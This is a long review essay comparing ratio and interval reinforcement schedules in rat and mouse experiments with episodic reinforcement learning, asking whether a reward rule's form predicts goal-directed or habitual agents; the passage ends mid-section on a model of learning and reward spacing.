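# Ratio and interval schedules in animals and in episodic machine reinforcement learning: where the analogy fails

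## Ratio and interval schedules, and how episodic training works

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which of an animal's responses bring a reward. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever and a dispenser drops food pellets according to the rule. The two basic kinds are ratio and interval schedules. A ratio schedule delivers a reward after a number of responses. An interval schedule makes a reward available after some time has passed, and the animal receives it at its next response.

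Ratio and interval schedules tend to produce different behaviour in animals. Animals trained on ratio schedules have often stayed sensitive to the value of the food they earn, pressing less after it has been made unappealing. Animals trained on interval schedules have more often kept pressing out of habit. Since many computer programs also learn from rewards, one might extend this finding to them and predict from the form of a program's reward rule whether training will produce an agent that pursues outcomes or one that repeats previously rewarded actions. Judging that inference requires some terms from both fields.

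### The four basic schedules

Ratio and interval schedules can each be fixed or random. A fixed ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, such as every tenth. A factory worker who earns a set sum for each batch of shirts is on this kind of schedule. On a random ratio schedule, each response has the same probability of reward, however many responses came before it, as with pulls on a slot machine.

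On a fixed interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a set time. *Reinforcement Schedules*, a chapter of an OpenStax psychology textbook, gives the example of a surgical patient whose drip allows one dose of painkiller an hour. The first press of the button after the hour delivers a dose, and earlier presses do nothing. On a random interval schedule, the reward becomes available at an unpredictable moment. Checking a phone for messages is similar, since a message can arrive at any time and then waits until the next check.

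The textbook calls the second member of each pair "variable". "Random" is stricter because it means the probability is constant. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) defines the random schedules exactly. On a random ratio schedule, each response is rewarded with probability q, so on average one response in every 1/q is rewarded. On a random interval schedule, a reward becomes available with probability r in each second, which takes 1/r seconds on average, and the next response is then certain to collect it.

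An interval schedule still requires a response, but waiting makes the next response more likely to be rewarded. Suppose r is 1/60 per second and a rat has just pressed. If it presses again after 5 seconds, the chance that a reward has become available in the meantime is 1 − (59/60)^5, or about 8%. After a minute, the chance is about 64%. On a random ratio schedule, waiting makes no difference. The two kinds of schedule therefore differ in two ways that people often confuse: how the response rate affects the reward earned over a session, and how waiting affects the chance that the next response is rewarded.

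### Feedback functions

In most of these experiments the rat may press at any moment, an arrangement that psychologists call a free-operant procedure, and its response rate is therefore its own choice. A feedback function is the curve that gives reward rate as a function of response rate. Write B for responses per minute and R for rewards per minute. For a ratio schedule,

R = nB

where n is the number of rewards per response: 1/20 if one press in twenty pays. The graph is a straight line through the origin. Twice the pressing brings twice the food, and there is no rate beyond which more pressing stops helping.

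For an interval schedule a common approximation is

R = B/(tB + a)

where t is the average time, in minutes, until a reward becomes available, and a is a constant that depends on how the animal spaces its presses. The formula comes from adding two waits. After each reward the rat must wait t minutes, on average, for the next one to become available. The reward then sits there until the next press, which takes a/B minutes. If presses fall at random moments, this second wait is 1/B and a equals 1; if they are evenly spaced, it is roughly half the gap between presses and a is about 1/2. The average gap between rewards is t + a/B, and R is one divided by that gap. As B grows the second wait shrinks towards nothing, and R creeps up towards 1/t without reaching it. That is the flattening curve. The clock sets a ceiling, and once the rat is pressing fairly often nearly all further effort is wasted.

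With n = 1/20, t = 1 minute and a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio | Rewards per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.952 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.976 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.984 |

At 20 presses a minute, the two schedules give almost the same amount of reward, but one more press per minute adds 0.05 rewards on the ratio schedule and only about 0.002 on the interval schedule. At two presses a minute, the extra press adds more on the interval schedule (about 0.08) than on the ratio schedule (still 0.05). Extra presses on an interval schedule therefore add little reward only when the animal already responds often.

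The interval formula is a contested approximation. A rat that presses in bursts and then wanders off leaves rewards waiting longer than its average rate would suggest, so no single value of *a* fits every pattern of pressing. Baum (1992), in *In search of the feedback function for variable-interval schedules*, considered the problem of finding the right function unsolved because no proposed function met all the theoretical and empirical requirements. He thought it worth solving because food in nature, as on interval schedules, often depends partly on factors outside the animal's control. The exact equation matters less here than the fact that the reward rate levels off as the animal presses faster.

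### Goal-directed action, habit and the devaluation test

Two rats can press a lever at the same rate, one through goal-directed action and the other out of habit, and an observer cannot tell which is which just by watching them press. Goal-directed action is behaviour that changes when the value of its outcome changes, without further training. The goal-directed rat presses because it expects a pellet and wants it. Habit is behaviour that the situation triggers, regardless of the outcome's current value. The habitual rat presses because the lever is in front of it and pressing was rewarded in the past.

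In the outcome devaluation test, the experimenter makes the reward unwanted, then gives the animal the lever again and counts presses without delivering any reward. Later work builds on the version in Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another free, regardless of what they did. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, which came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to one food by having the rats associate its taste with illness. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. In the test, when neither food was delivered, the experimental rats pressed less than the controls.

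The design rules out some simpler explanations. Every rat had acquired an aversion to something, so illness or a general loss of appetite could not by itself explain the difference between the groups. Later reacquisition tests showed that the controls' aversion was about as strong as the experimental group's, so a weak aversion in the controls could not explain it either. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the experimental rats could not learn then that pressing produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. A pure habit contains no record of the food, so rats acting only from habit would have kept pressing as before.

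*Predictive representations* (2024) reviews this literature and reports that rats' behaviour is goal-directed after moderate training and in complex tasks, but habitual after extensive training. Habits seem harder to induce in people by repetition alone. De Wit and colleagues tried five times with healthy volunteers and failed each time.

Researchers usually translate the distinction into machine learning terms as a difference between algorithms. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each result is worth, and combines the two when it chooses. If the pellet loses value, the learner's preference for the lever falls at once. A model-free learner stores only a running score for each action, built up from past rewards, so devaluing the pellet doesn't change the score until the learner presses again and gets the devalued pellet. However, *Predictive representations*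 also notes that a learner that merely stores which situations tend to follow which, without planning, can pass the basic devaluation test too. Passing therefore shows that behaviour depends on the outcome's current value, but not that the learner thinks ahead.

### How episodic training works

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to receive more. Much of this training is divided into episodes, each of which is one run through a task from a starting state to an end. The task then resets.

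*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for such tasks. Its two main commands are "reset", which puts the environment in an initial state, and "step", which carries out one action, moves the environment on and returns a new observation and a reward. The simulation moves forward only through "step", so time in it is step time, counted in the learner's decisions, whereas a rat in a box is subject to elapsed time, the seconds that pass whether or not it does anything.

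The cooking tasks in *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) are a small example of episodic training. They take place on a grid no larger than five squares by three. The agent has six actions: four moves, "wait", and "interact", which operates the counter next to it. It fetches an onion, puts it in the oven, waits for the soup to cook and carries the soup to a delivery counter. Delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If 200 steps pass without a delivery, the episode ends without a reward.

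The recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one such run is its trajectory. The sum of the rewards is its return, here 1 or 0. The sum is often discounted, meaning that each reward shrinks by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a delivery on step 30 is worth about 0.75 at the start of the episode and one on step 60 about 0.55, so the discounted return is higher when the cook delivers sooner.

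One of these tasks is a small fixed interval schedule. The oven runs a hidden timer. Interacting with it before the target time does nothing, and the agent can collect the soup at any point afterwards. But the timer counts steps, and the agent loses nothing by checking the oven on every step until the soup comes out.

Learning happens between runs or batches of runs. For each situation, the program uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every available action. Pednekar and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, which belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients. In the simplest of these methods, the training program collects some trajectories, compares their returns, and slightly adjusts the parameters so that the actions in the high-return trajectories become more probable in the situations where they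 occurred. A successful run strengthens everything the agent did, including a useless early check of the oven, and the effects of useless actions average out only over many runs. Training on the oven task lasted 900,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per episode, so it included at least 4,500 episodes.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates what an update strengthens inside the program with a system that earns reward for picking up trash. The update increases the influence of whatever internal circuits led the system to grab the trash. On this account, those circuits may amount to something like a motive and still fall well short of a coherent long-term goal.

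Language models go through the same kind of process. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, the model's own outputs are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the task is a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a solution one word or part of a word at a time. Each of these choices is a step, and the finished solution is the trajectory. A checking program compares the final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0, which is the return. If the model has written sixteen solutions to a problem and four are right, the update makes the choices in those four more probable and, in most versions, the choices in the other twelve less probable. The model then starts a new problem with no record of the last one, and only the change in its parameters carries over.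 Reward training can also run over many actions in a software environment, with a single reward for how the whole episode turns out. Schulz and Scheuber consider this setting closest to an animal experiment because what happens to the agent depends on its own actions.

Some training methods also use experience replay, in which the training program saves individual transitions (a situation, the action, the reward, and the situation that followed) and trains on them again later, usually in random order. A fruitless check of the oven from the first hour of training might contribute to an update long afterwards, alongside transitions from hundreds of unrelated episodes.

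### The analogy

The analogy starts by sorting training rewards by their feedback functions, which describe how the reward earned depends on the rate of work. Ratio-like rewards grow with the work done, such as a point for every item an agent collects, every test its code passes, or every problem it solves. Interval-like rewards are limited by a clock or a cap, so past a certain rate of work more effort earns almost nothing. Examples are berries in a game that regrow once a minute, a scoring service that accepts one submission an hour, and a bonus that stops at ten points per run. In animals, ratio schedules have tended to go with goal-directed action and interval schedules with habit. If the analogy held, training on ratio-like rewards would yield goal-directed agents, which drop an action once its outcome loses its value, while training on interval-like rewards would yield habit-like agents,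 which keep performing it. A developer could then tell something about an agent's dispositions from the reward rule alone, before training began.

The analogy has some substance. The feedback functions are arithmetic, so they apply to anything that responds and collects rewards. The animal finding is supported by a matched experiment from 1983, in which ratio-trained rats were more sensitive to devaluation than interval-trained ones. One prominent explanation of such results also uses quantities that anyone could compute for a machine. In *A theory of actions and habits*, Pérez and Dickinson (2020) propose that goal-directed control depends on the correlation between the rate of an action and the rate of its outcome. In their model, habit strength grows separately, from the surprise of each reward that closely follows a response, and the total tendency to respond is the sum of habit strength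 and goal-directed control. A ratio schedule keeps the correlation positive as long as the animal varies its pace, while an interval schedule lets it fall towards zero.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, a computational account of how the brain learns to act, reaches a partly similar explanation in a different way. The part of its model that sets how vigorously to act assumes that reward rises in proportion to effort, which is true on a ratio schedule but not on an interval schedule.

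The prediction is also testable, at least in outline. Schulz and Scheuber sketch a devaluation experiment for a machine. The experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless, then tests the agent without feedback so that it learns nothing during the test. They propose comparing brief with extended training. Comparing ratio-like with interval-like training would need only a different pair of agents.

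The analogy is still an inference from the animal results, and it has no known author. The nearest published work compares other things. *Predictive representations* sorts learners by algorithm. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an artificial agent that chooses between a "lever press", which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and "leisure", which always gives 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stops being rewarded, and the experiment measures how much the agent still presses after 750 trials without that reward. A press rewarded with a fixed probability is a random ratio schedule, and every agent in the experiment trained on it; only the amount of training varied. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on AI alignment, describes reward as "imposing a reinforcement schedule" that builds computations inside a model. The essay discusses which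 actions earn reward, and its example does not distinguish schedules based on responses from schedules based on time.

The analogy between rats and machines could fail in three places. First, an interval schedule depends on time that passes whether or not the animal acts, but many training environments do not change until the learner takes its next step. Second, a rat experiences its schedule continuously, whereas resets divide a machine learner's history into separate runs and replay shuffles it. Third, the gradient update is computed from the returns of particular trajectories and may not reflect the slope of a feedback function at all.

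## Animal experiments on what separates ratio from interval training

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported the animal finding behind the analogy in *The effect of the instrumental training contingency on susceptibility to reinforcer devaluation* (1983). They trained rats to press a lever for a reward on either a ratio or an interval schedule, devalued the reward, and then tested the rats without delivering it. Devaluation reduced pressing more in the ratio-trained rats than in the interval-trained rats.

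The comparison depends on yoking, which means matching one group's reward probability or reward rate to another's. Rats on ratio schedules usually press faster than rats on interval schedules, so without yoking the groups would differ both in how many rewards they received and in how likely each press was to be rewarded. Either difference might explain the devaluation result. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams matched the probability that a press was rewarded, so that probability cannot explain why the ratio-trained rats were more sensitive to devaluation.

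Yoking cannot match both the probability of reward per press and the rate of reward if the two animals press at different rates, though. Suppose a ratio-trained rat presses 60 times a minute and one press in 20 earns a pellet, so it gets three pellets a minute. Its partner on an interval schedule presses 30 times a minute. If the experimenter matches the probability of reward, the partner gets only 1.5 pellets a minute. Matching the reward rate instead gives the partner three pellets a minute, but then one press in ten earns a pellet.

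Pérez and colleagues argue that reward probability alone cannot explain why ratio-trained animals press faster than interval-trained ones. The difference appears when experimenters match the schedules on reward probability. It also appears when they match reward rate, even though each press is then more likely to be rewarded on the interval schedule. If response strength depended only on the chance of reward, animals would press equally fast under matched probability and faster on the interval schedule under matched rate. The objection applies to several computational models of learning as well as to older psychological theories.

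### Separating pauses from the feedback function

Ratio and interval schedules still differ in two ways after yoking. Only the interval schedule rewards long pauses, and only its feedback function flattens as responding speeds up. Comparing the two schedules therefore cannot show which feature matters, so experimenters have built hybrid schedules that have one feature without the other.

| Schedule | Does a longer pause make the next press more likely to pay? | Does faster pressing keep raising the reward rate? |
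|---|---|---|
| Random ratio | No | Yes |
| Random interval | Yes | No, it levels off |
| Regulated-probability interval | Hardly at all | No |
| Random interval with linear feedback | Yes | Yes |

The regulated-probability schedule removes the payoff for pausing. A computer tracks the rat's recent speed and sets the probability that the next press will pay to

P = t/(Tm)

where T is the intended time between rewards, m is a number of recent gaps between presses, and t is the total time those gaps took. Pérez and colleagues used the last 50 gaps. Take an intended interval of 30 seconds and a rat that presses every 2 seconds. Its last 50 gaps took 100 seconds, so P is 100/1,500, or about 6.7%. If the rat settles at twice that speed, P falls to 3.3% and the reward rate stays the same. If it instead pauses once for 12 seconds, t rises to 110 seconds and P only to 7.3%. On an ordinary random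 interval schedule with the same average interval, the 12-second pause would give the next press a 33% chance of paying.

Pérez and colleagues trained three groups of 12 rats in two phases of ten sessions each. The first group stayed throughout on a random ratio schedule that rewarded one press in 20 on average. The second group had a regulated-probability schedule that reproduced the times between the first group's rewards. The third group began on a ratio schedule that rewarded one press in ten, then moved in the second phase to an ordinary random interval schedule yoked to the first group.

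In the first phase, there was no detectable difference in pressing between the ratio and regulated-probability groups (p = 0.17). In the second phase, the interval rats pressed more slowly than both the ratio rats and the regulated-probability rats (p = 0.03 against the regulated-probability group). Reward rates were similar by then, at 1.79 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule, 2.08 on the regulated-probability schedule and 1.62 on the interval schedule. On the interval schedule, the gap before a rewarded press was on average 3.3 seconds longer than the rat's usual gap between presses, while on the other two schedules it was much shorter than usual. Rewarded pauses therefore seem to explain much of the difference in speed.

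These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The reported degrees of freedom for the comparisons of pressing range from 57 to 70, with only 12 rats in each group, which suggests that the tests treated each rat's last three sessions as separate observations. The interval rats had also come from a schedule that delivered rewards more than twice as often, so some of their slowness may reflect the drop in reward rate. Only the first press in any second could earn a reward, which limited the ratio schedule, too, to about three pellets a minute.

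Earlier experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether rewarded pauses explain the whole difference. As Pérez and colleagues recount, Tanno and Sakagami (2008) trained four rats on all three kinds of schedule and also found similar pressing on the ratio and regulated-probability schedules. But Dawson and Dickinson (1990), who had three yoked sets of three rats pull a chain, found faster responding on the ratio schedule than on the regulated-probability one. The flat feedback function may have slowed those rats even without a reward for pausing.

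A random interval schedule with linear feedback tests the opposite combination. A longer pause still makes the next response more likely to be rewarded, but rewards become available sooner as the animal responds faster, so the feedback function rises as it does on a ratio schedule. Reed, Hildebrandt and colleagues, in *Rats' performance on variable-interval schedules with a linear feedback loop*, found that rats still pressed faster on a ratio schedule with an equivalent feedback function. Reed (2015), in *Rats show molar sensitivity*, found that adding linear feedback to an interval schedule left response rates about the same at various reward frequencies.

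In another of Reed's experiments, which Pérez and colleagues describe, rats pressed about as fast on the linear-feedback schedule as on a ratio schedule when a stiff lever kept pressing slow. When a light lever allowed fast pressing, they pressed faster on the ratio schedule. So the slope of the feedback function may matter when rats press slowly, while rewarded pauses govern their speed when they press fast.

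All these results concern how fast rats press. A rat can press fast out of habit, so the hybrid schedules explain the difference in pressing speed between ratio and interval training better than the difference in sensitivity to devaluation.

### Rate-correlation theory

Pérez and Dickinson offer a theory that covers both. In their theory, the animal remembers 20 samples of 20 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. It counts the responses and rewards in each sample, then computes the correlation between the two counts across samples.

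Suppose, in an example shortened to five samples, that a rat makes 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 presses in successive samples. If every fourth press produces a reward, the rat receives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rewards, and the correlation between presses and rewards is 1. On an interval schedule, it might receive 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 rewards for the same presses, and the correlation is 0. The rat on the first schedule has evidence that pressing more brings more food.

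This correlation sets the goal-directed strength. Surprising rewards build up a separate habit strength, and the theory adds the two together. Devaluation removes only the goal-directed part. With made-up values, a ratio-trained rat might have a goal-directed strength of 0.5 and a habit strength of 0.3, while an interval-trained rat has a goal-directed strength of 0.1 and the same habit strength. Devaluation would cut the first rat's total from 0.8 to 0.3, a fall of more than 60%, and the second rat's from 0.4 to 0.3, a fall of 25%. The interval-trained rat's total falls by a smaller percentage because habit makes up more of it.

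A ratio schedule does not guarantee a high correlation. If each press pays with probability q, the expected correlation between presses and rewards is

ρ = σ/√(σ² + μ(1 − q)/q)

where μ is the average number of presses per sample and σ is their standard deviation from sample to sample. The second term under the root comes from luck, since the number of rewards varies even when the rat presses at a constant pace. Take 20 presses per sample and a schedule on which one press in 20 pays. If the rat's pace varies a lot, with σ = 10, the correlation is about 0.46. If its pace is steady, with σ = 2, the correlation is about 0.10, and with only 20 samples in memory, chance alone could easily produce a value that large. When one press in five pays, the same two values of σ give correlations of 0.75 and 0.22.

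This explains how extended training could turn an action into a habit even on a ratio schedule. As the rat settles into a steady pace, σ shrinks and so does the correlation, but the habit remains. Pérez and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated the correlations their rats experienced. Early in training, the correlation was higher when one press in ten earned a reward than when one in twenty did (p = 0.02). By the end of the second phase, it was close to zero in all three groups.

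Some evidence from people also supports the theory. The experiment in *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation* trained each participant on ratio and interval schedules and matched both reward probability and reward rate. People responded more on the ratio schedule under either kind of matching. Responding did not differ between two kinds of interval schedule with equivalent correlations but different reward probabilities. Like the experiments with hybrid schedules, this one measured performance and did not test what happens when the reward loses its value.

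Pérez and Dickinson present their model as an account of free-operant behaviour. The restriction matters because an animal can learn about its own effort from the correlation only if it sets its own pace. When the experimenter decides when each response can happen, that timing largely determines how many responses fall into each sample.

### Evidence against the correlation

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) challenge rate-correlation theory most directly in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. They ran four experiments with rats on interval schedules. In the first, they gave some groups a strong correlation between response rate and reward rate and others a weak one. The theory predicts more habit in the weak-correlation groups, but the rats in all groups were goal-directed.

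The second experiment repeated the comparison on schedules that gave rewards less often, and the rats behaved habitually, again regardless of the correlation. The third confirmed that the frequency of reward caused this change in behavior. According to a later account of the work, rats were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training when a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, but not when the average was 45 seconds. With extensive training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became goal-directed as well. That reverses the usual finding that long training produces habit, and it does not fit easily with a theory in which steadier pressing weakens goal-directed control.

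In the fourth experiment, Garr and colleagues compared fixed with random intervals. Goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner on the fixed schedule, though it also appeared on the random schedule after extensive training. DeRusso and colleagues had already found a similar advantage for fixed intervals in mice. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that fixed and random interval schedules share the same overall relation between response rate and reward, so that relation cannot explain the difference in behaviour. The schedules differ in how well the animal can predict when the next reward will become available.

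Garr and colleagues showed that rats can be either goal-directed or habitual on an interval schedule, and that the correlation did not determine which. They did not compare interval schedules with a ratio schedule, so the correlation might still contribute to the 1983 result.

If steady pressing removes the correlation, rats should also form habits after long training on ratio schedules, but the evidence conflicts. Adams reported in 1982 that extended training made rats insensitive to devaluation, whereas Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that goal-directed control lasted, and Garr and co-workers reported the same in 2021. Rate-correlation theory could explain lasting goal-directed control if the rats kept varying their pace, but experimenters would have to measure that variation to find out.

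*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* traces habit to rewarded pauses instead. Its model treats an animal's behaviours as a network in which lever pressing is one of several. An interval schedule selectively rewards switching from other behaviours to pressing. A rat that has been grooming for a while has a good chance of reward when it returns to the lever, so the schedule strengthens the transition from grooming to pressing. As more behaviours come to lead to pressing, the network's structure changes and pressing becomes a habit. This account would link rewarded pauses to devaluation, which the hybrid-schedule experiments did not do. Its support so far comes from simulation, and the paper proposes an animal experiment to test it against the account based on correlation.

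### Choice and the frequency of reward

Most of these experiments gave the rat one lever. Kosaki and Dickinson showed in 2010 that a second lever can matter as much as the schedule. Their rats could press either of two levers, each earning a different food on a random interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Even after extensive training, the rats pressed less for a devalued food. Rats that had one lever and received the other food for free formed a habit.

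Rate-correlation theory can explain this result because switching between levers makes the press rate on each lever vary, even if the rat always presses at the same pace. While a rat works at the left lever, it makes no presses on the right lever and earns nothing from it. Suppose that five of ten samples contain 12 right-lever presses each and bring 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 rewards, while the other five contain no presses and no rewards. The five active samples show no correlation between presses and rewards because the number of presses is constant, as it would be if the rat pressed steadily on a single lever. Across all ten samples, the correlation is 0.75.

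Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, tested whether the rat has to make the choice itself. They ran three experiments with 24 rats each, presenting two levers one at a time. They used only interval schedules, with a reward becoming available on average every 15 seconds on the rich schedules and every 90 seconds on the lean ones. The lean group worked up to 90 seconds through shorter intervals in the first few days.

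In the first experiment, each lever earned a different food, and both levers followed the same schedule. Twelve rats trained on the rich schedule and twelve on the lean one, in five-minute components. Over 15 sessions, the rich group earned about 1,400 rewards and the lean group about 470. After Hu and colleagues devalued one food, the lean group pressed less for it than for the other food (p < 0.01), but the rich group showed no reliable difference (p = 0.64). A test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently gave p = 0.09, so the results suggest but do not establish that the groups differed, even though the effect was significant in only one of them.

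The rich group had also earned three times as many rewards. In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues reversed this difference by changing how long each lever stayed available, so the rich group earned about 470 rewards and the lean group about 1,400. Both groups were sensitive to devaluation. The lean group had earned about 700 rewards from each lever, far more than usually produces a habit with one lever.

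These results are hard to explain with a 400-second memory. In the lean condition of the second experiment, each lever stayed available for about 24 minutes, so most of the rat's memories would have covered only one lever. Switching levers could then restore the correlation only briefly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a larger memory that can combine separate periods at the two levers.

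In the third experiment, every rat worked on both schedules, one on each lever, with food pellets as the only reward. Each rat earned about 235 pellets from the rich lever and 700 from the lean one. Twelve of the 24 rats then learned an aversion to the pellets. The aversion reduced pressing on both levers (p < 0.001 for each). The drop was larger on the rich lever, but the rats with the aversion still pressed that lever more than the lean one, relative to how much they had pressed each during training.

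Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward strengthens goal-directed action and habit at the same time. Devaluation would then remove the goal-directed pressing, causing a large drop, while the stronger habit would keep some pressing going. If so, their results need not contradict those of Garr and colleagues. Rats on a lean schedule may start out insensitive to devaluation because they are slow to learn what the action produces, and become goal-directed after enough rewards. Rats on a rich schedule may learn this quickly and then develop a strong habit after many more rewards. Hu and colleagues call the idea speculative, but it fits the broad pattern across both sets of experiments, in which the same interval schedule can produce goal-directed or habitual behaviour depending on the amount of training and whether there is another lever.

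### Closeness in time as a rival explanation

Garr and colleagues discuss another candidate, contiguity, which is how closely rewards follow actions. One measure of it is the average time between a response and the next reward. For a rat that presses steadily on a random interval schedule, this is roughly the average interval between rewards, or about 15 seconds on a 15-second schedule and 45 seconds on a 45-second one. If longer gaps make it harder to learn what an action produces, goal-directed control should develop more slowly on the 45-second schedule but still appear with enough training, as Garr and colleagues found.

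Contiguity might also explain the advantage of fixed intervals. A rat that has learned a fixed interval of 60 seconds can concentrate its presses near the end. If it spreads them evenly over the last 20 seconds, the average wait from press to reward is 10 seconds. On a random interval schedule with the same average interval, the rat cannot predict when the reward will come, so the average wait stays near 60 seconds.

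How contiguity would separate ratio from interval schedules is less clear when the reward rate is the same, but the pattern of pressing around each reward may matter. Rewards on ratio schedules tend to arrive during bursts, with several other presses just before them, whereas rewards on interval schedules tend to arrive after pauses, with few presses nearby. Pérez and colleagues measured the gaps before rewarded presses, and their results fit this description. Rewarded pauses could weaken goal-directed control by putting more time between most presses and the food, though Pérez and colleagues did not test this with devaluation.

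Delaying the reward does not by itself separate the contiguity explanation from rate-correlation theory, because both predict that delay will weaken goal-directed control. If presses fall evenly through a 20-second sample, a 10-second delay moves half of the resulting rewards into the next sample, where the number of presses may be different. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that contiguity may work by strengthening the correlation. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the delay while keeping the experienced correlation constant, or the reverse.

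### What the analogy would have to carry over

If rate correlation explains the animal results, a machine learner would need more than a reward that grows with the amount of work. It would have to vary its rate of action and record how much it did and how much reward it received over successive stretches of time, and its goal-directed control would have to depend on the correlation between the two. Even then, the reward rule alone would not predict the result. In the experiment by Pérez and colleagues, rats on a ratio schedule experienced no higher correlation than rats on the regulated-probability schedule, although the ratio schedule's feedback function sloped upward and the other schedule's was flat. A developer would also need to know how often actions were rewarded and how much the agent's pace varied during training.

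Rewarded pauses would matter only if rewards became available while the agent did nothing and the agent could learn that an action is more likely to be rewarded after a wait. One could then predict from the rat experiments that the agent would act more slowly. Predicting that it would also ignore a change in the value of its reward would require the learner to have a counterpart to a further mechanism, such as the change in the behavioural network.

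If contiguity were what mattered, developers would sort training rewards by the delay between an action and its reward and by the number of rewards the agent had already received, rather than by schedule. A berry that regrows every few seconds might then produce goal-directed behaviour sooner than a bonus for every thousandth item collected, although the berry follows an interval rule and the bonus a ratio rule. Developers would also have to decide whether to measure the delay in seconds or in steps.

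The choice experiments suggest that the actions available to an agent also affect whether it stays goal-directed. Many machine agents can choose among several actions that lead to different results, so they are more like Kosaki and Dickinson's two-lever rats than a rat with one lever. If the comparison holds, such agents might stay goal-directed on an interval-like reward, and a developer could infer little from the reward rule about whether an agent is goal-directed.

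Rate-correlation theory also assumes that the animal has both a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that the schedule changes their relative strength. A purely model-free learner has only running scores for its actions, so it has no separate knowledge of outcomes for a ratio schedule to strengthen.

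## Animal experiments on elapsed time and separated trials

The schedules, delays and memory windows in the lever-pressing experiments are all measured in elapsed time, not time steps. This matters only if animals learn differently when the same events are further apart in time. Recent work with mice suggests that they do, at least when learning what a signal predicts.

### Learning and the time between rewards

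Psychologists have long known that spaced practice teaches more per repetition than crammed practice. Yet most theories of reward learning treat each pairing of a signal with the reward that follows it as the unit of learning, so more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* by changing the time between pairings.

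Burke and colleagues played a quarter-second tone to thirsty mice held still in front of a spout, which delivered a drop of sugar water one second after the tone ended. Mice that have learned the connection lick before the sugar water arrives, so the researchers treated the start of this early licking as the sign of learning. Two groups of 19 mice trained for about an hour a day. Mice with an average of 60 seconds between pairings got 50 pairings a day and needed an average of 94 to learn. Those with an average of 600 seconds between pairings got six a day and needed an average of 8.8. Smaller groups trained with other gaps.

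| Average gap | Mice | Pairings needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 6 | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 19 | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 5 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Each total time is the number of pairings needed multiplied by the average time between rewards, which is 4.25 seconds longer than the gap. Three mice, all from the 30-second and 60-second groups, never learned and are left out of the averages.

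Learning per pairing grew in proportion to the time between rewards, for intervals of up to 600 seconds. Suppose a mouse that gets a reward every minute needs 90 pairings to learn, which take 90 minutes. If the rewards come every ten minutes, it learns ten times as much from each pairing, so it needs only nine pairings, which still take 90 minutes.

On logarithmic axes, the line through the first four groups has a slope of −1.06, statistically indistinguishable from the −1 expected under exact inverse proportion. A line through four averages can fit well partly by luck, but the tenfold difference between the two large groups is hard to explain that way. The rule failed at one hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings.

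Burke and colleagues also recorded dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, a region involved in reward learning. Many neuroscientists think this brain chemical signals the difference between expected and actual reward. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in five mice with 60-second gaps, after 3.6 pairings in seven mice with 600-second gaps, and after two in the mice with one-hour gaps. The same scaling held for punishment. Mice that received shocks three times as far apart learned to freeze at a warning tone after about a third as many shocks.

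Mice with longer gaps also had fewer rewards per day, which might have kept the sugar more exciting. But 18 mice that got only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned no faster per pairing than the ordinary 60-second group. Keeping another six mice in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their sixth pairing did not speed up learning either. So six rewards bunched at the start of an hour did not have the same effect as six spread through it.

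Another experiment changed the time between rewards but not the time between tones. When the tone still came every minute but only half the tones brought sugar, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. They had heard about as many tones as the mice that got sugar every time. This result alone doesn't show that animals need a clock in seconds, because the rewards were also twice as far apart in trials. The comparison between 60-second and 600-second gaps separates the effect of seconds from the effect of trials. A simulation that contained only the tone, the pause and the sugar, and then skipped to the next tone, would produce identical records for those two groups.

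### Why spacing might matter

Burke and colleagues explain the scaling with a model called ANCCR, which several of them had helped to develop. Its learner looks backwards from each reward and asks how often the tone came before it. It then converts the answer into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward)/p(tone)

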